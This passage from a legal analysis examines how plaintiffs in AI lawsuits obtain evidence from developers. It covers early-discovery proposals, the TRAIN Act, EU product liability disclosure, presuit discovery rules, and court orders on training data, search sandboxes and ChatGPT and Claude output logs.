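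Two juries later found for the Times, and Palin's appeal from the second verdict was still pending when Gelbach wrote. *Palin* is good evidence that a small amount of discovery can get a case past the plausibility standard, but not that cases which get past it this way will go on to win. A critic could fairly say that an hour of testimony led to years of litigation over a claim that failed.

### Cost, fishing and extra disputes

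Opponents worry that early discovery would bring back the expense that *Twombly* was meant to prevent. *An Alternative to Iqbal* tests this concern with a simple model. Even if a suit has no chance of winning, the defendant will settle for any amount below the cost of defending it. The plaintiff profits if the settlement is more than the cost of filing.

Suppose full discovery would cost a developer $10 million, a motion to dismiss $100,000, and a narrow early search $200,000. Without early dismissal, the developer might pay almost $10 million to settle a baseless suit. If the judge will certainly dismiss the suit on the complaint alone, that figure falls to $100,000. If the judge orders the search first, it rises to $300,000. Early discovery makes baseless suits more attractive in this example, but it preserves 98% of the saving from dismissal on the complaint alone. Courts could make the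 plaintiff pay for the search, which would bring the figure back to $100,000, but few rejected job applicants could afford it.

The model's weak point is the assumption that the early search stays small. If the search cost $5 million, most of the saving would disappear. The same essay favors a different remedy, in which defendants commit to never settling baseless suits, so that nobody can profit from filing one. This wouldn't shut out plaintiffs who sue in good faith and need discovery. But it works only if plaintiffs believe the commitment, and a company facing a $10 million bill will be tempted to break it.

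Early discovery stays limited only if judges refuse requests that are too broad, and some clearly do. Yeary (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, describes a plaintiff who sought discovery while motions to dismiss were pending. The court found the requests "sweeping in scope" and no different from full discovery. Yeary also covers an earlier case, *Gallego v. Tandem Diabetes Care*, in which the court gave the plaintiff 30 days to rewrite his complaint about a diabetes device. On day 28 he asked for 13 categories of documents, including the complete design files. He said public information about the device was inconsistent, but he didn't identify the inconsistencies or explain how the documents would resolve them.

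The *Gallego* court refused discovery mainly because a plaintiff needs a plausible claim before getting any. But the request was so broad and vague that it would probably have failed under Rule 12(k) too. *Rodriguez v. Plymouth Ambulance Service* (2009), which Malveaux discusses, is a better comparison for the proposals. A prisoner suing over poor medical care needed the names of the few staff who had treated him, which the defendants had and he could not get on his own. The appeals court let him use discovery to get them, and said the principle was not limited to prisoners.

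The strongest objection is that the new rules would create more to argue about. The two sides could dispute what the plaintiff needs, whether she could get it elsewhere, how well the defendant searched, and then whether the amended complaint is plausible. Gelbach replies that a judge could order the discovery without first deciding the motion to dismiss, and that some defendants would not file the motion if they knew the plaintiff would find the missing facts. Existing motions are also expensive, and *Mission to Dismiss* argues that the costs and delays of motions to dismiss and for summary judgment could in some cases equal or exceed those of discovery.

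The first part of Gelbach's reply is doubtful. His draft lets the judge deny the motion if the complaint is already good enough, so a judge would often have to study the motion before ordering anything. The second part is more convincing for a company that knows it did what the plaintiff alleges. A large developer that is unsure, or expects the early search to find nothing, would still have good reason to file the motion.

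### Dividing discovery into stages

Courts in AI cases have used a related method, in which discovery proceeds in stages after a claim survives a motion to dismiss. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the suit by two Black homeowners over how the insurer handles claims, the first stage produced about 14,700 pages but no claims data.

Policies and manuals can describe how the company's software is supposed to work, but only claim records can show whether Black customers faced more paperwork and longer waits than white customers. A limited first stage of discovery can therefore be expensive for the defendant and still leave out the most important evidence. A sample of 5,000 claims, with dates, document requests and outcomes, might have been more useful than all those policies and manuals.

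A plaintiff may receive a well-chosen sample of records and still be unable to compare groups because the records omit a characteristic such as age or race. Workday says the data it produced for Mobley contains no ages, and an insurer might not record its customers' race. A judge who orders early discovery in a discrimination case should therefore find out what the database contains and, if necessary, decide how an expert may estimate the missing characteristic.

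In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the suit over software that predicts how much care patients need, the court refused to split discovery into stages. Staged discovery works best when the early question can be answered from its own small set of records. To learn whether software or physicians decided the care of a few patients, the patients' lawyers would probably need the same manuals and witnesses as for all the other patients. Splitting discovery in such a case could mean searching the same files and questioning the same employees twice.

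Neither case tests plausibility discovery directly, because the plaintiffs in both had already shown that at least one claim was plausible. The cases do suggest that a judge should decide what early discovery to allow by identifying the record that would settle the disputed allegation. Limiting the number of pages or requests doesn't ensure that the plaintiff gets that record.

### A claim against a developer under Rule 12(k)

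Suppose a novelist believes a developer trained its model on three of her books. The books sold few copies, and the model won't reproduce long passages from them. A public file list shows all three are in a pirated archive. A former contractor has written online that the developer used "a big book archive," without naming it. The novelist sues, alleging that the developer copied this pirated archive, including her books. The developer moves to dismiss, arguing that there are many book archives and that she is guessing.

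Under the proposed Rule 12(j), the developer would have to identify the allegation it considers a guess and respond to it. Its lawyers would have to make a reasonable inquiry before denying the allegation, so someone would probably have to check whether it is true. The developer could say it doesn't know, but that would be awkward because it has the training data.

The novelist then asks for the entire training dataset. A judge would probably find this disproportionate at this early stage, given the expense and the trade secrets, but would have to consider an alternative. The developer could search its stored training data for 30 long passages chosen by the novelist, ten from each book. An engineer would state under oath which datasets the search covered and whether the company had deleted any others. The novelist has no other way to get this information, since the model won't reproduce the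 text and membership tests reveal very little about a book that appeared once in a closed model's training data.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that the developer used the books, and that the search would find them 95% of the time if the developer had used them and report a false match 1% of the time if it hadn't. In 1,000 such disputes, the search would produce 95 correct matches and 9 false ones, so a match would raise the probability that the developer used the books to about 91%. The search would find nothing in the other 896 disputes, and the developer would have used the books in only five of those, or about 0.6%. A match would therefore give the novelist the facts for a strong amended complaint, while a search that found nothing would give the developer good evidence that she was wrong.

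These figures depend on the developer searching honestly and competently. The New York Times and other outlets allege that OpenAI wrongly denied being able to run searches they had requested, so a judge might have a neutral expert run or check this one. The search could also miss books that the developer had paraphrased before training. The model weights would be a poor substitute because they are far more sensitive than the results of a text search, and a membership test run on them would give much weaker evidence of what was in the training data.

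The novelist might also want to allege that the company's executives knew the archive was pirated. A passage search can't show that, so she would need emails or testimony. The judge could allow an hour of questions for one executive, as in *Palin*, but there would be little need at this stage, because copyright infringement doesn't require proof that the defendant knew it was infringing. If the copying claim survives, she can look for the emails in ordinary discovery.

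## Laws that set their own threshold for claimants

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her books normally has to persuade a judge, through her complaint or a request for early discovery, before she sees any records. Some laws specify what a person must show to get a particular kind of record. The least demanding require only a sworn statement of belief, while others require evidence that a judge has to weigh.

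| Rule | What the requester must show | Who decides | What opens | If the holder refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US copyright subpoena (1998) | A notice identifying infringing material, and a sworn statement of purpose | Court clerk | The identity of an alleged infringer | Ordinary subpoena enforcement |
| TRAIN Act (US bill) | A sworn belief that the developer trained on at least one of the requester's works | Court clerk | Copies or records of the requester's own works in the training data | Ordinary enforcement, plus a presumption of copying |
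| EU Product Liability Directive | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | Judge, during a lawsuit | Relevant evidence the defendant holds | A presumption that the product is defective |
| Texas Rule 202 | A likely benefit greater than the burden, or a risk to justice without the testimony | Judge, before a lawsuit | Testimony, sometimes with documents | Contempt of court |
| Norwich Pharmacal order (England) | A good arguable case that someone committed a wrong, and a need for the information | Judge, usually before a lawsuit | Information from someone who became involved in the wrong | Contempt of court |
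| Delaware shareholder inspection | Some evidence from which a court could infer possible wrongdoing | The company, then a judge | Mostly board-level records | A court order, then contempt |

### The TRAIN Act

The U.S. Congress's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), a bill usually called the TRAIN Act, would let the novelist get an answer without suing. She would give the clerk of any federal district court a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration that she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained a generative model on at least one of her works. She would also swear that she wants the records to find out whether this happened and will use them only to protect her rights. If the papers are in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without anyone checking whether her belief is reasonable.

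The developer would then have to give the copyright owner copies of her works from the training material, or records that identify them "with certainty." She could ask only about her own works, but believing that the developer had used one of them would be enough to ask about them all. A record label that suspected the use of one song, for example, could ask about its whole catalog.

The word "subjective" protects people who are honest but wrong. A court could penalize only requesters who acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove because it depends on what they privately believed. Chen, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, questions whether this would prevent strategic misuse. The limit to the requester's own works is probably the better safeguard, because a competitor that bought the rights to one novel would learn only about that novel. A publisher with 100,000 titles could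 still learn a good deal about how a developer chose its data. The bill also forbids requesters to share what they receive "without proper authorization or consent," but it does not specify whose consent they need or whether they may show the records to an expert.

If the developer fails to comply, a court would presume that it copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. Even if the presumption stood, the developer could defend a lawsuit by arguing that the copying was fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission. The bill covers records of which works the developer used, not where it got them, so an author who wanted to show that her book came from a pirate site would probably still need discovery.

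Chen expects developers to face much higher costs because they would have to document every step from data collection to training. The bill does not require this, although the presumption would give developers a good reason to keep records. Once a developer has indexed its data, it can search for the text of a named novel fairly easily, but finding every cropped or recolored copy of a photograph is harder.

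A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify and list the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects on Techdirt that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and that software companies can register code without revealing it. This is a serious problem for AB 412 but a much smaller one for the TRAIN Act, because it relies on owners to come forward with their own works. According to CalMatters' *AB 412*, a committee held the bill back on August 13, 2026, near the end of the two-year session.

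The TRAIN Act has not become law either. Two senators from each party introduced the current version in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. PolicySoup's *TRAIN Act* lists the House bill as still in the Judiciary Committee. The bill tracker PolicyRisk shows that it gained another cosponsor in July 2026 and shows no recorded votes. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

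Chen also sees a risk of a presidential veto because the Trump administration prefers light regulation. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the administration wants courts, not Congress, to decide whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. The TRAIN Act would leave that decision to the courts, so it doesn't directly conflict with this position, but it would help people bring the lawsuits that the administration hopes developers will win.

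### The 1998 subpoena it copies

Senator Peter Welch's summary of the bill, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), says the sponsors modeled the process on an existing one for internet piracy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk to learn who posted infringing material. The owner has to identify the material and swear to use the name only to protect the copyright.

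In 2003 the record industry used this power to obtain more than a thousand subpoenas for the names of people it suspected of sharing music. Some identifications were wrong. The industry sued a grandmother in Massachusetts whose Macintosh could not run the file-sharing program in question, then dropped the case. That December a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover internet providers that merely carried their customers' data. The industry then had to sue unnamed defendants and ask judges for the names.

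A later case shows how someone can use a copyright subpoena for something other than protecting a copyright. An anonymous Twitter user posted photographs in tweets mocking a billionaire's private life. A company that claimed copyright in the photographs got a subpoena ordering Twitter to identify the user, and Twitter objected. In 2022 a federal judge canceled the subpoena, partly because the tweets were probably fair use and partly to protect anonymous speech.

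A clerk can't catch this kind of misuse, so protection depends on the recipient paying a lawyer to object. Large AI developers can afford that more easily than an anonymous critic can. A mistaken TRAIN Act request would also usually do less harm, since the requester would learn about her own works rather than a stranger's name. However, users of the 1998 law must identify specific infringing material at the start, whereas a TRAIN Act requester could begin without any visible copying. This is the main reason the bill would appeal to authors whose books a model never reproduces, and also the main reason to expect many unsuccessful searches.

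### Disclosure in EU product liability suits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, sets a higher threshold and can give claimants access to many more records. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and it counts software and AI systems as products. Under Article 9, a judge can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the person suing for compensation has presented "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim." This differs from the US plausibility standard, which a plaintiff can meet with allegations alone.

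Suppose an AI health app recommends a dangerous dose of insulin and a patient ends up in the hospital. The patient has the conversation and the hospital records, and a doctor who repeated the question 20 times got the same advice eight times. This evidence should be enough to make a defect plausible. The patient could then ask for the developer's tests of dosing errors in that version of the app, but probably not for every safety test the company has run, because the judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

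The judge has to consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, and can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing. Defendants can request evidence from claimants too. If a layperson would struggle to understand a record, the judge can require the developer to present it in a form they can follow. The directive's introduction also covers new documents that a defendant creates by compiling or sorting existing evidence. Such documents would help a claimant who receives a million log entries and cannot afford an engineer to interpret them.

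If a developer wrongly withholds the tests, the court will presume that its product is defective. The patient must still prove the injury, but the court will also presume that the defect caused it if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. The developer can rebut both presumptions.

This penalty is strong within a single case but may not force disclosure. Suppose the patient's claim is worth €200,000 and the withheld tests would help 300 other patients with similar claims. The developer could lose €200,000 by refusing but would risk €60 million by complying. The directive leaves other sanctions, such as fines, to national law, so some courts may have no way to make refusal more expensive.

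Disclosure may also fail to settle a case because the system is too complicated. Article 10 therefore lets a court presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them. According to the introduction, claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make their case hard to prove. Courts also presume a defect if a product lacks the logging that the law requires, which discourages companies from avoiding evidence by never recording it.

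Many people in AI disputes cannot use these rules. The directive covers death, physical and medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. A European job applicant in Derek Mobley's position would have no claim under it, and neither would an author suing over copyright. The mother who sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide would have a much better chance, although a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful words are information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Nobody yet knows whether courts will apply that reasoning to software that generates advice for one user.

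### Which countries have adopted the directive

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the EU corrected the original text, which set the start a day later. An AI system sold before December 9 stays under the old law unless its developer substantially modifies it, which could happen through an update or the system's continued learning.

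Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve other states had drafts, according to Reed Smith. In Germany, the vote in the Bundestag, its parliament, was set for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the bill passed that week. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

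These delays matter because a directive binds governments, and an injured person generally cannot enforce it against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may have no power to order the disclosure it describes.

The national versions also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares two drafts. Denmark's would let courts order a defendant to create documents by organizing what it already has. Finland's would limit courts to existing evidence and rule out fines for refusal. The Finnish approach fits poorly with the directive's description of evidence, and it would leave the presumption of defect as the main pressure on defendants to disclose.

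Reed Smith also warns companies that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. Workday kept its bias tests out of discovery in California because its lawyers had directed them. A company that ran safety tests through its own legal department might not be able to do the same in parts of Europe.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It covered fault-based claims, including claims over discrimination, and its disclosure rules applied to high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. A rejected job applicant could have asked the software's provider for evidence and, if refused, asked a court to order disclosure before suing for damages. The applicant would have needed to present facts and evidence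 that made a claim plausible. If the provider then disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached the relevant duty of care.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Job applicants in Europe can still rely on a weaker rule from *Meister*, a 2012 case about an engineer whom a company twice rejected for the same job without explanation. The EU's highest court held that she had no right to learn about the person hired, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

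### Investigating before a lawsuit

Rule 202 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure lets people ask a judge for permission to question someone under oath before suing. The judge can allow this if the questioning may prevent a failure or delay of justice in an expected lawsuit, or if the likely benefit of investigating a possible claim outweighs the burden. The requester doesn't have to show that the claim is plausible.

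Other states set different requirements for presuit discovery. Dodson (2010) explains in *Federal Pleading and State Presuit Discovery* that Pennsylvania requires the information to be material and necessary to the complaint, and that Ohio allows a petition from someone who cannot write a complaint without it. New York requires some showing that a claim exists but denies discovery to anyone who already knows enough to sue. A person with moderately good evidence could therefore have too much to get early discovery in New York but too little for a federal complaint.

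The best data on use come from Texas. Dodson cites an estimate by Lonny Hoffman that people used Rule 202 about 4,000 times from 1999 to 2005, or roughly 600 times a year. In Hoffman's survey in *Access to Information, Access to Justice*, half of the responding lawyers and judges had seen at least one Rule 202 deposition. About 60% of the depositions were for investigating a possible claim, and the rest were for preserving testimony. These figures show that the rule is useful and did not flood the courts. They don't include how many investigations found anything, or how many people avoided a pointless lawsuit because the answers showed they were wrong.

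The law firm Sidley points out that requesters often use the rule on third parties who may never become defendants. That could help a rejected applicant ask an employer whether its software ever scored her, but it can also burden people whom nobody intends to sue. *In re Makayla Montoya-Frazier and Buckle Bunnies Fund*, a 2026 appeals court opinion by Wallach, describes a man's petition to get documents from a group that helps Texans pay for abortions and to question one of its founders. The trial judge granted the petition over the group's objections. Whatever the merits of his claim, a presuit deposition lets an opponent learn about a controversial group's work before making any formal accusation.

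Two limits would keep many AI claims out of Texas courts. HMB Law explains that the court must have authority over the potential defendant. This may be hard to show for a developer based in California. The court must also be able to hear the kind of claim the requester is considering. Only federal courts hear copyright claims, so an author probably could not use Rule 202 to ask about training data. A Texan who suspects discrimination by hiring software has a better chance, because state courts can hear those claims.

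English courts have a narrower tool, the Norwich Pharmacal order. In a 1973 case, a company knew that importers were infringing its chemical patent but didn't know who they were. Customs officials did, and the House of Lords ordered them to disclose the names. The officials had done nothing wrong, but they had handled the goods. An applicant today needs a good arguable case that someone committed a wrong, and must show that the order is necessary and proportionate. The applicant normally pays the costs of whoever holds the information, which discourages speculative requests but also excludes people who can't afford it.

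These orders suit a person who wants to know which user generated a fake video of her, or which broker sold her photographs to a developer, but they are less suited to a general search of a developer's own conduct. Claimants have also abused them. In 2012 a company working with makers of pornographic films sought the names of more than 9,000 customers of an internet provider and planned to demand £700 from each. The judge granted part of the request but found the sum unjustified and insisted on supervising the letters, which a court clerk who only stamps forms could not have done.

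### Shareholders and the credible basis

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. Shareholders investigating mismanagement must show a "credible basis" to suspect it, which takes some evidence but not proof that wrongdoing probably occurred. In *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006), a shareholder who thought three executives had been paid too much lost because he had only his suspicion. In 2019, a judge let Facebook shareholders inspect records about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm had obtained data on millions of users. Those shareholders cited news reports and Facebook's earlier privacy settlement with the government.

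In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of company records shareholders can get, though they still need a proper purpose. The law now lists the available records, mainly minutes, board materials, financial statements and similar formal documents. A shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity," and each record must relate specifically to that purpose. To get other specific records, such as emails, the shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary. The company can impose reasonable confidentiality terms.

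At an AI developer, a shareholder with a credible basis could probably see a presentation warning the board about a dangerous test result, but usually not the underlying test. That division makes sense for questions about what directors knew, but it gives managers a reason to keep bad results out of board materials. Delaware thus requires much more proof for access to other records than for formal ones, and someone who was harmed by the model but owns no shares cannot use this law to get either.

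### Presuming use instead of opening the records

Some European lawmakers want to help authors by shifting more of the burden of proof to AI developers. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would have courts presume that an AI system used a protected work if any indication from its development, deployment or output made this seem likely. The developer could then prove otherwise. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a similar presumption against developers that fail to meet transparency duties.

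Under the French version, an author would not have to ask for records. She might present an output that closely follows her plot, and the developer would have to search its data to answer her claim. A developer with good records could do this cheaply, so the presumption might bring out the same facts as a disclosure order. Unlike the TRAIN Act's presumption, it would apply even if the developer had not refused a request.

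Such a presumption would be wrong more often for works that developers were less likely to have used in the first place. Suppose an indication is twice as likely if the developer used the work as if it did not. For a popular news site, the indication might raise the chance of use from perhaps 80% to 89%. For an obscure book with a 10% chance, it would raise the chance to only 18%, so the presumption would be wrong about four times in five. Courts could reduce such mistakes by requiring stronger indications for obscure works, such as a long passage that appears nowhere else online.

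Developers object that they would have to prove a negative. That objection is fair from a small company that built on someone else's model and has never seen its training data, but less convincing from a company that collected the data itself and can search it.

A presumption of use also addresses only whether the developer used the work. EU law allows commercial text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has reserved the right, so a developer could accept the presumption and still argue that its use was lawful. If that argument fails, the author may win compensation without learning which copy the developer used, where it came from or who approved it.

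## What courts have ordered AI developers to hand over

A US plaintiff whose claim survives a motion to dismiss can ask the developer for particular records, such as a dataset, a month of logs or the results of a test. Magistrate judges, who handle discovery for the judge in charge of a case, have ruled on many of these requests, mostly in copyright suits. At this stage, the parties argue over whether each item is worth producing.

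### The tests for each request

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires material sought in discovery to be relevant and proportional. Relevance is fairly easy to show, because a record doesn't have to prove anything on its own. To assess proportionality, a judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor usually favors an outsider, since the developer holds nearly all the information.

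Courts differ on who has to persuade the judge. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's discovery order of May 19, 2025 put the initial burden on the party asking for the material. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas put it on the party that objects. *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors' suit over the Llama models, gives the clearest account of how much a requester needs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (2025), requesters have to show that discovery is "a worthwhile endeavor" in light of the Rule 26 factors, but they don't have to prove their case to get it.

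Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and it can block access to even a highly relevant record. A related rule protects work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A lawyer's opinions and strategy get nearly complete protection, but a requester can obtain factual work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

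Trade secrets get weaker protection. A judge may count the risk of a leak as part of the burden of producing the material and limit who sees it, but secrecy alone has not kept plaintiffs in the copyright cases from getting access to training data.

### Training data

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to give the book authors suing it in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* a complete GPT-4 dataset, English Colang, in its original format. He also told the two sides to write a new security protocol. Before the plaintiffs asked for this dataset, OpenAI had already produced two others, LibGen 1 and 2, which allegedly contained pirated copies of their books, according to Debevoise. The plaintiffs said that English Colang included web pages that "very likely" contained their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025). They could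 inspect it under rules the two sides had agreed on, but they apparently found it hard to navigate that way, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over "English Colang Dataset" to book authors* (2025) notes.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson made finer distinctions that month in *Kadrey*. The authors suing Meta wanted the data it had used to fine-tune Llama. They relied mainly on a Meta witness's testimony that some fine-tuning data was "based on" a dataset that presumably contained copyrighted books. The witness did not make clear whether any text from the books remained in the fine-tuning data.

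Judge Hixson ordered Meta to produce the data it had used to train Llama to avoid intellectual property violations. He acknowledged that the authors couldn't prove that parts of their books were in that data, because they didn't have it, but he found it enough that those parts "may have or could have" ended up there. Meta objected that any such passages would only duplicate training data it had already produced. The judge replied that the authors could investigate the full scope of their claim. This is a low threshold, since it requires only a possibility supported by some testimony.

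The judge refused to order Meta to hand over fine-tuning data on other safety topics, such as elections and suicide, because the authors' original request concerned only Meta's efforts to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted text. He also refused to order production of the raw material from which Meta had made the fine-tuning data, calling it "massive" and "of dubious value." He based this second refusal on Meta's Llama 2 paper, in which the company reported setting aside millions of outside examples in favor of fewer, better ones.

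Cen and colleagues object that the judge turned Meta's account of a design choice into a finding about the burden of discovery. They have a point, because Meta's account does not estimate what production would cost, and text that is poor for training a chatbot can still be good evidence of copying. But the suit concerned the use of books in training, so a copy Meta set aside before training would have been less relevant.

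The claims in a suit also limit what a judge will order a developer to hand over. In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata of two collections of pirated books (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata*, 2026). The publishers also asked for every document about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to acquire books. Van Keulen postponed that request until the district judge decided whether the publishers could add claims about BitTorrent.

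The *Kadrey* plaintiffs already had such a claim, because Meta's BitTorrent software may have uploaded books to others while downloading them. In September 2026, Judge Hixson ordered Meta to produce the command histories of every server it had used for the BitTorrent downloads, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. A command history records what an operator typed, so it may show whether anyone changed the upload settings. Meta said the logs it had already produced were enough.

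Meta's earlier searches had missed a good deal of evidence. According to Cen and colleagues, its corporate witness testified that the company could find no evidence of what it had downloaded. In April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs from 2022. According to the plaintiffs' later motion, another storage location, which Meta did not search until September 2025, contained evidence of downloads that Meta had said never happened. By then the district judge had ruled that training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. Cen and colleagues suggest that the incomplete record may have affected that ruling. This is possible, but the judge relied mainly on the lack of evidence that the market for the books had been harmed, and download logs provide little information about such harm.

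### Searching on the developer's machines

Cen and colleagues explain that OpenAI set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which lawyers and experts for the New York Times and the Daily News could search its training data for the outlets' articles. OpenAI did not give the outlets copies of the data. This "sandbox" kept the data under OpenAI's control but left the outlets to do the technical work on an unfamiliar system.

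On November 14, 2024, after the outlets had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The outlets said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI attributed the loss to improper handling of the sandbox. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the outlets could no longer reliably tell where their articles had appeared. They then asked OpenAI to admit or deny that it had used each of their articles. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million such requests and refused to answer them.

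The solution was for OpenAI to search its own data using two lists from the outlets, one of web addresses and one of six-word sequences from their articles. Searching by address misses copies on other websites, and searching by six-word sequence misses paraphrases. Six words can also match by chance, so a single match is weak evidence, but dozens from the same article would be strong evidence.

Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, agreed to nearly the opposite arrangement with Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios, and a magistrate judge approved it on September 29, 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model, along with captions and other associated data. The copies go into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers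 and experts control and Midjourney cannot access. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath.

The studios therefore don't depend on Midjourney to keep their search results safe, although a breach at a law firm could now expose the data. The two sides split the costs of transfer and storage, which an individual illustrator probably couldn't afford. The process was also slow, since the order came ten months after Midjourney formally chose to produce these records.

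### Output logs

In November 2024, nearly a year after suing, the New York Times learned that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs, according to Cen and colleagues. OpenAI argued that keeping chats that users had deleted would conflict with privacy laws and its commitments to those users. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to save all output logs it would otherwise delete, and the district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end this general duty as of September 26, but OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had saved and keep saving those linked to web domains the news outlets had named. The order came more than 16 months after the complaint and couldn't recover chats OpenAI had already deleted.

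Parties also argue over how many logs a developer must produce. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers wanted records from six months of Claude conversations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) that searching all of them raised problems of feasibility and burden, and it required a statistically significant sample instead. It also barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample was unrepresentative.

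The publishers and Anthropic then disagreed about the sample's margin of error. Both used a 95% confidence level and assumed that 6 in every 100,000 records would be relevant. In *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers asked for 5% and Anthropic for 25%. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose about 11.3%, which both sides' experts had accepted as statistically valid.

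| Proposal | Margin of error | Records in the sample | Relevant records expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| Court | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| Publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of relevant records in the sample. If a sample should contain 300 on average, the actual number will typically differ by about 17 (the square root of 300), and by no more than 34, or 11.3%, in 95% of samples. Halving the margin would take four times as many records.

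Anthropic's expert submitted a declaration that cited an article under a false title and false authors. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation. The judge struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the mistake reduced the credibility of the whole declaration.

OpenAI relied on the *Concord* sampling method to argue for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, but then tried to produce only the conversations that a search linked to the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She pointed out that the *Concord* court had later ordered production of all 5 million Claude records. OpenAI had already spent two and a half months removing identifying details from the logs, and in her view it had not explained why this and the protective order were not enough to protect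 users' privacy. She later ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in the related class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026. OpenAI had compared the logs to wiretapped phone calls, but he found the privacy interest weaker because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. He also applied a deferential standard of review, under which he upheld her rulings as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law," as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

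Conversations unrelated to the news matter because calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles requires knowing how often it doesn't. But even 20 million logs are a small sample of tens of billions. If ChatGPT copied a long passage in one conversation per million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. At one per 100 million, there is about an 82% chance that the sample would contain none, although users would have received hundreds of copies.

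In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law, so they can show what the model did without the filter. OpenAI had only "recently discovered" the logs, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Judge Wang also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the witness it chose to testify for the company, and that his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to rulings quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She did not decide then whether to penalize OpenAI.

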